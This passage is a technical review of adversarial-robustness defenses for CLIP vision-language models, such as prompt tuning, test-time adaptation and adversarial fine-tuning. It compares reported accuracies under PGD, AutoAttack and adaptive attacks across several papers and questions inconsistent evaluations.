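The lead over the best competitor under AutoAttack, 48.9% against 16.6%, is suspiciously large. Moving from PGD to AutoAttack cost NAP-Tuning one point, but it cost FAP 22 points and APD 27. Luo and colleagues had found drops of only three to five points for FAP and APD. Averaging over the eight datasets that both papers used shows where they disagree:

| Method | PGD-100, APD paper | PGD-100, NAP-Tuning paper | AutoAttack, APD paper | AutoAttack, NAP-Tuning paper |
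|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAP | 44.7% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 17.6% |
| APD | 47.5% | 41.3% | 42.9% | 14.5% |
| NAP-Tuning | not tested | 49.8% | not tested | 48.6% |

The papers roughly agree about PGD. Under AutoAttack they differ by more than 20 points for the same methods, encoder and budget.

One explanation is that some competitors had trained on the wrong data. NAP-Tuning's scores indicate that it trained on labeled images from each dataset. The earlier TAPT paper, by Wang and colleagues, tested prompts that were trained only on ImageNet and then applied to the other ten datasets. Its version with visual prompts, APT-V, averaged 16.3% under AutoAttack. The corresponding method in the NAP-Tuning paper, AdvPT-V, averaged 16.4%, and the two methods' scores are within one point on all 11 datasets. The version with separate prompts in both encoders averaged 17.2% in the TAPT paper and 16.6% in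 the NAP-Tuning paper, where it was the best competitor.

The results on clean images also suggest that AdvPT-V was not trained on labeled satellite images. It classified 28.1% of clean satellite images correctly, much worse than undefended CLIP. Visual prompts trained on satellite images scored 70.0% in the APD paper, while APT-V, trained on ImageNet, scored 26.7%.

FAP's 37.8% under PGD suggests that it was trained on each dataset, but its 16.1% under AutoAttack nearly equals the 16.2% that an ImageNet-trained FAP scored in the later TAME paper. The AutoAttack figures for FAP and APD may therefore come from different trained models than the PGD figures. This doesn't prove a mistake, because the group could also have run AutoAttack differently in the two papers. Only a retest of the same trained models would settle the question.

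When APD's figures are taken from its own paper, NAP-Tuning still leads under AutoAttack on all eight shared datasets, but the average lead shrinks to about six points. Satellite images account for more than two-fifths of that lead. APD is more accurate on clean images, at 75.7% compared with 73.1%. On ImageNet, NAP-Tuning is 1.6 points more accurate than APD under attack but seven points less accurate on clean images. This comparison is rough because the two methods were trained with different numbers of passes through the data and different attack strengths, but it is probably closer to the truth than a lead of 32 points.

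### When the images come from an unfamiliar dataset

For the TAME paper, some of the same researchers trained NAP-Tuning and its competitors on ImageNet and tested them on all 11 datasets. Wang and colleagues report these averages for ViT-B/16:

| Defense | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Separate prompts in both encoders | 22.7% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
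| FAP | 22.1% | 16.2% | 11.7% |
| NAP-Tuning | 16.8% | 15.1% | 3.4% |

NAP-Tuning beat the other two on ImageNet, with 24.9% under AutoAttack, but fell behind on average across the other datasets. On flowers it scored 5.5%, compared with 86.2% when it had trained on flowers. The corrections the refiners learn seem to fit the training data closely. Wang and colleagues say they updated only prompts in the competing methods, so it is unclear how they handled the TokenRefiners. But NAP-Tuning's ImageNet score is close to the 28.3% in its own paper, so the refiners were probably present and trained.

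The 3.4% under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack isn't comparable with the other figures. In its usual form, CW looks for a perturbation with a small total squared change and doesn't cap the change to any single pixel. Wang and colleagues used the default settings of a public software library and don't say that they enforced the 1/255 limit. They seem not to have, since CW did more damage than AutoAttack to all three defenses in the table, which would be surprising if both attacks had the same limit. The AutoAttack figure of 15.1% is the better measure of how well NAP-Tuning transfers.

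### Retraining the encoder instead

Defenders willing to change CLIP's weights can train the image encoder on attacked images. Zhang and colleagues compared NAP-Tuning with TeCoA, the early fine-tuning method, on ViT-B/32. TeCoA averaged 36.8% accuracy on clean images and 21.5% under the PGD-100 attack, while NAP-Tuning averaged 69.1% and 44.9%.

The NAP-Tuning paper doesn't say what data TeCoA was trained on for this comparison. TeCoA is usually used to produce one encoder that works on datasets it never trained on. If it was used that way here, NAP-Tuning had the advantage of labeled examples from every dataset in the test. When NAP-Tuning was trained only on ImageNet, its PGD average on ViT-B/32 was 14.5%, lower than TeCoA's.

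Fine-tuning has also improved since TeCoA. An attack aimed at "a photo of a dog" may fail against a fuller description of a dog. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked images of six kinds of animal. Every attacked image became less similar to the standard text, but only 64.8% also became less similar to richer descriptions written by a language model. Their method, SAFT, therefore trains the encoder on attacks against many descriptions at once. On 15 datasets outside its training data, SAFT was at least 3.85 points more robust than earlier fine-tuning methods and had the second-highest clean accuracy among them.

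The most expensive option is to train on attacked images from the beginning. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, did this with a web collection of about a billion images and captions to produce a model called ΔCLIP. They compared it with larger versions of TeCoA and FARE, the gentler fine-tuning method, at a budget of 4/255. ObjectNet, in the table below, is a set of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions:

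| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ObjectNet, clean | ObjectNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 71.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 39.6% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 43.9% | 9.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 42.9% |

TeCoA and FARE were fine-tuned on ImageNet, so they lose accuracy mainly on ObjectNet. ΔCLIP kept most of its accuracy on both datasets, though it lost eight points on clean ObjectNet images. Part of its advantage comes from a larger encoder and different training data. Adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training.

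For someone with one fixed task and labeled images for it, APD or NAP-Tuning takes less compute than retraining the encoder. Training needs only one graphics card, and removing the added parts restores the original CLIP. But each task needs its own training, and accuracy on clean images of familiar subjects can fall by as much as 25 points. Retraining the encoder is worthwhile when one model has to serve many tasks, including ones not yet specified, but fine-tuning it lowers accuracy on unfamiliar images, and most users lack the resources to train one from scratch.

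## Adjusting prompts for each image: TAPT and TAME

APD and NAP-Tuning protect best on the datasets they were trained for, but someone who deploys CLIP often can't predict what images people will send or which classes they will ask about. TAPT (Test-Time Adversarial Prompt Tuning) and its successor TAME are meant to protect CLIP on datasets the defender has no training images for. Both start with prompts trained on ImageNet and adjust them separately for each incoming image, without using its label or any information about whether someone has tampered with it.

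### One image through TAPT

Before deployment, the defender trains one set of prompts on attacked ImageNet photographs and another on clean ones. With each set in place, the defender runs ImageNet through the image encoder and stores the mean and variance of the features at every layer. The prompts trained on attacked images become the starting prompts. When a new image arrives, TAPT does the following:

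1. It makes 63 copies with random crops and flips, which gives 64 views including the original.
2. It classifies all 64 with the starting prompts and keeps the most confident tenth, about six views. This discards crops that cut out the object.
3. It computes a loss from those views and changes the prompts by one gradient step to lower it.
4. It classifies the image with the adjusted prompts, then restores the starting prompts.

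The loss has two parts, and neither needs a label. The entropy loss measures how uncertain the model is after averaging its predictions over the selected views *H*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ent}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k\log\bar p_k,\qquad \bar p_k=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{v\in H}p(k\mid v,P)$$

Here *p*(*k* | *v*, *P*) is the probability of class *k* for view *v* with prompts *P*. If the probability of "cat" is 90% for one view and 20% for another, the average is 55% and the entropy is 0.69, close to the maximum for two classes. If it is 90% for both, the entropy is 0.33. Lowering the entropy therefore makes the views agree, but the entropy is equally low when they agree on the wrong class.

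The alignment loss gives the adjustment a better sense of direction. It compares the mean μ<sub>*l*</sub> and variance σ<sub>*l*</sub><sup>2</sup> of the views' features at each layer *l* with the values stored for the robust prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\|\mu_l-\mu_{adv,l}\|_1+\|\sigma_l^2-\sigma_{adv,l}^2\|_1\Big)$$

A second term, ℒ<sub>clean</sub>, does the same with the values for the clean prompts. The full loss is

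$$\mathcal{L}_{TAPT}=\mathcal{L}_{ent}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{clean}$$

Wang and colleagues set α to 0.5 as a compromise between robustness and clean accuracy. Suppose the stored mean of one feature is 2 for the clean prompts and 4 for the robust ones. Because the loss adds up absolute differences, setting α to 0.5 means that any value between 2 and 4 gives a loss of 1, while a value of 7 gives a loss of 4. The loss therefore pulls unusual features back into the range between the two stored means, but is the same throughout that range.

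### Results on unfamiliar datasets

On ViT-B/16 at a budget of 1/255, TAPT averaged 53.8% accuracy under AutoAttack over 11 datasets, compared with 17.2% for the same kind of prompts trained on ImageNet and then kept fixed in both encoders.

TAPT also improved clean accuracy, by an average of 10.4 points over the fixed prompts. That baseline is a low one, because the fixed prompts had damaged CLIP's accuracy on some unfamiliar images. The figures for undefended CLIP below come from the NAP-Tuning paper:

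| Clean images | Undefended | Fixed prompts | TAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 63.8% | 65.8% |
| Satellite images | 48.3% | 17.2% | 48.3% |
| Pets | 89.1% | 80.7% | 82.5% |

On these three datasets, TAPT recovered some or all of the accuracy that the fixed prompts had lost, but did not improve on the original CLIP.

TAPT's adjustment added about 0.17 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100 graphics card. In *ATAC*, a paper on another test-time defense, Su and Balogh (2025) measured 3.6 seconds for 1,000 images with undefended CLIP (ViT-B/32) on a different card. Even allowing for the differences in hardware and model, TAPT probably makes classification more than ten times slower.

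Restoring the starting prompts is essential. When Wang and colleagues never reset the prompts over a long run of attacked images, accuracy fell from 49.9% to 0.48% on ImageNet and from 47.9% to 3.8% on the other ten datasets. Resetting after every 32 images worked slightly better than resetting after each one on ImageNet, but worse on the other datasets. Carrying changes over would also let an attacker send images designed to spoil the prompts for other users, so Wang and colleagues recommend resetting after every image.

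### TAME: a mixture of five prompts

TAME replaces TAPT's single set of prompts with five, called experts. The reasoning is that different attacks distort different images in different ways, and one set of prompts may be unable to correct them all. A small network called a router examines the image's tokens and gives each expert a weight π<sub>*e*</sub>. The weights add up to 1, and the prompts that CLIP receives are the weighted average:

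$$\tilde P(x)=\sum_{e=1}^{5}\pi_e(x)\,P^{e}$$

TAME updates both the experts and the router with one gradient step for each image. It adds two penalties to TAPT's loss, one for when the router relies too heavily on one expert and another for when the experts become too similar. It also uses 256 views instead of 64. TAME added about the same time per image as TAPT, but on a newer graphics card.

TAME's average under AutoAttack was 0.3 points higher than TAPT's on ViT-B/16, with large differences between datasets:

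| AutoAttack, 1/255 | TAPT | TAME |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55.1% | 60.8% |
| Pets | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Flowers | 55.1% | 50.3% |
| Satellite images | 44.4% | 36.8% |
| Average, all 11 datasets | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| Average without ImageNet | 53.7% | 53.4% |

TAME's gain over TAPT in the overall average comes entirely from ImageNet, which was also the source of the starting prompts and stored statistics. On the ten datasets TAME is meant to help with, it did slightly worse than TAPT, and the pattern was the same on ViT-B/32. Under PGD, TAME did better on those ten datasets, averaging 50.5% compared with TAPT's 47.9%, so the evidence that it improves on TAPT is mixed.

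TAME's clean accuracy averaged 63.4%, about two points below undefended CLIP in the NAP-Tuning paper. It did better than CLIP on ImageNet and pets, but scored 59.8% on flowers, where CLIP scored 70.7%.

Wang and colleagues also tested TAME's two losses separately, using PGD on ImageNet. The alignment loss alone gave 57.6%, the entropy loss alone 30.5%, and the two together 61.7%. They report 25.3% for the five experts without any adjustment, but that matches their result for ViT-B/32. Their main results give 28.0% for ViT-B/16, and against that baseline the entropy loss alone would add only 2.5 points. Alignment clearly accounts for most of the gain here, although it should help most on ImageNet because the reference statistics come from that dataset.

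With a single expert, TAME scored 51.2% on ImageNet, close to TAPT's 49.9%. Using four times as many views therefore seems to contribute little, and most of the gain on ImageNet comes from the mixture. Seven or nine experts did slightly worse than five.

The adjustment also helps less on a stronger encoder. It raised the average under PGD by 26 points on ViT-B/16, from 25.7% to 51.6%, but by only six points on ViT-L/14, where the unadjusted experts already scored 53.8%. Extra gradient steps help most against larger perturbations. At 4/255, increasing the steps from one to four raised TAME's average from 18.3% to 28.8%.

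### Why did AutoAttack do less damage than PGD?

AutoAttack should be the harder test, yet both TAPT and TAME scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. So did R-TPT, another defense from 2025 that tunes prompts for each image. R-TPT lowers the entropy of each view separately and then takes a weighted vote among the views. These are the averages that Wang and colleagues report for ViT-B/16:

| Defense | Adjusts to each image | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
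|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts in both encoders | No | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| TAME's five experts, left fixed | No | 25.7% | 10.8% |
| R-TPT | Yes | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| TAPT | Yes | 48.1% | 53.8% |
| TAME | Yes | 51.6% | 54.1% |

The defenses with fixed prompts behaved as expected, and only the three that adjust to each image did better against the stronger attack. The same happened on ViT-B/32.

The most likely explanation is that the attacks targeted a model without the adjustment, either the original CLIP or CLIP with the starting prompts. AutoAttack would then be better at fooling that model, but the adjustment could still counter its images more easily. This is an inference from the scores, since neither paper specifies exactly which model was attacked. The attack formula in both papers fits this inference, because it contains the two encoders and the class text but no adjusted prompts.

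The attacks may instead have run through the adjustment, but the random crops may have interfered with them. In that case, too, the scores would probably overstate the defenses' robustness.

The results on aircraft photographs are further evidence that the attacks were not optimized against the complete defense. TAME classified 17.4% of the clean photographs correctly, 18.7% of those altered by AutoAttack and 23.0% of those altered by the CW attack. An attacker optimizing against the complete defense could have kept accuracy at 17.4% by leaving the photographs unchanged.

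Su and Balogh saw a more extreme version of this with their own defense, ATAC. It rotates and flips the image and measures how the embedding moves. If the movements all point the same way, ATAC treats the image as attacked and corrects the embedding along that direction. Under PGD at 4/255, ATAC averaged 80.9% accuracy over 13 datasets, but only 60.2% on clean images. When they raised the perturbation limit to half the range of pixel values, its average on six of the datasets rose from 81.4% to 88.7%.

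Their explanation is that an ordinary attack pushes the embedding directly away from the correct class, so a defense that can estimate the direction of the push can reverse it. When they used attacks that relied less on the correct label, ATAC's accuracy dropped to between 35% and 54%. TAPT and TAME may benefit from a similar effect, because they also compare altered copies of the image, but nobody tested this directly in the work described here.

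### Attackers who don't know about the adjustment

Testing against an attacker who is unaware of the adjustment is reasonable, because a company can keep the adjustment private on its servers, as it can with AdvPT's prompts. Scores like TAPT's 53.8% are relevant when the attacker is an outsider who has only the public CLIP.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) state this assumption openly in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. Their attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know what the user does to the image at test time. Their defense, TTC (test-time counterattacks), relies on the observation that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. When TTC detects this unusual stability, it perturbs the image to push its embedding away from where the attacker left it.

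On ViT-B/32, TTC raised average accuracy over 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2% under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255, while clean accuracy fell by less than two points. At 4/255, TTC reached 20.6%, but this required settings that lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.7% to 34.0%. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on ordinary image classifiers showed that adaptive attacks can get around test-time defenses. They outline an adaptive attack on TTC but report no results for it.

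### Attackers who do know

Su and Balogh did test adaptive attacks, two against TTC and two against ATAC, at a budget of 4/255. These are the averages over six datasets:

| Defense | Ordinary PGD | Weaker adaptive attack | Stronger adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| ATAC | 76.7% | 24.3% | 7.2% |

Both defenses lost most of their robustness. The result for ATAC is especially convincing because its inventors designed the attacks and had little reason to make them stronger than necessary. They call the remaining robustness "nontrivial", which is fair for the weaker attack but generous for the stronger one.

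These numbers don't apply directly to TAPT, because the budget was four times as large as in TAPT's main test and neither TTC nor ATAC starts from prompts trained on attacked images. TAPT isn't guaranteed to keep even the 17.2% that its fixed counterpart scored under AutoAttack, since an attacker could look for images that make the adjustment itself go wrong.

R-TPT is a closer relative, and there is some evidence of how it holds up against a better-informed attacker. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give their attacker access to every part of the defense. The attack handles random crops by averaging gradients over several random draws at each step. The lead they report for their own method, CLBP, over R-TPT implies that R-TPT scored about 46% on pictures of everyday objects and 13% on textures. In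 Su and Balogh's tests with ordinary PGD, R-TPT had scored 68% and 27% on the same datasets at 4/255, and more at 1/255. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different settings, but it suggests that R-TPT loses much of its robustness against the stronger attack and keeps some.

Repeated attempts help the attacker too. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of attack attempts on each image from one to eight, CLBP's accuracy on pets fell from 85.2% to 54.9%. Testing with a single attempt may also overstate the robustness of other defenses that, like CLBP, classify randomly altered views.

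Neither the TAME paper nor the main text of the TAPT paper reports an attack that simulates the prompt adjustment, and the outside tests described above cover other defenses. TAPT's robustness against an attacker who accounts for the adjustment is therefore unknown, but the results for TTC and ATAC are a reason to expect a large drop in robustness.

Defenders can also argue that such attacks take too long. Su and Balogh count it in ATAC's favor that an adaptive attack took 0.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 for TTC. Attacking TAPT would take longer. Running its adjustment at each of 100 steps would take about 17 seconds per image at the speed Wang and colleagues report, and following the gradients through the update would add to that. But someone who wants to get one particular image past a filter can easily wait a minute. The time is a bigger obstacle for researchers, who would need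 more than nine days on one graphics card to attack all 50,000 ImageNet test photographs this way. A sample of 1,000 would take about five hours, or most of a day if the gradients tripled the time.
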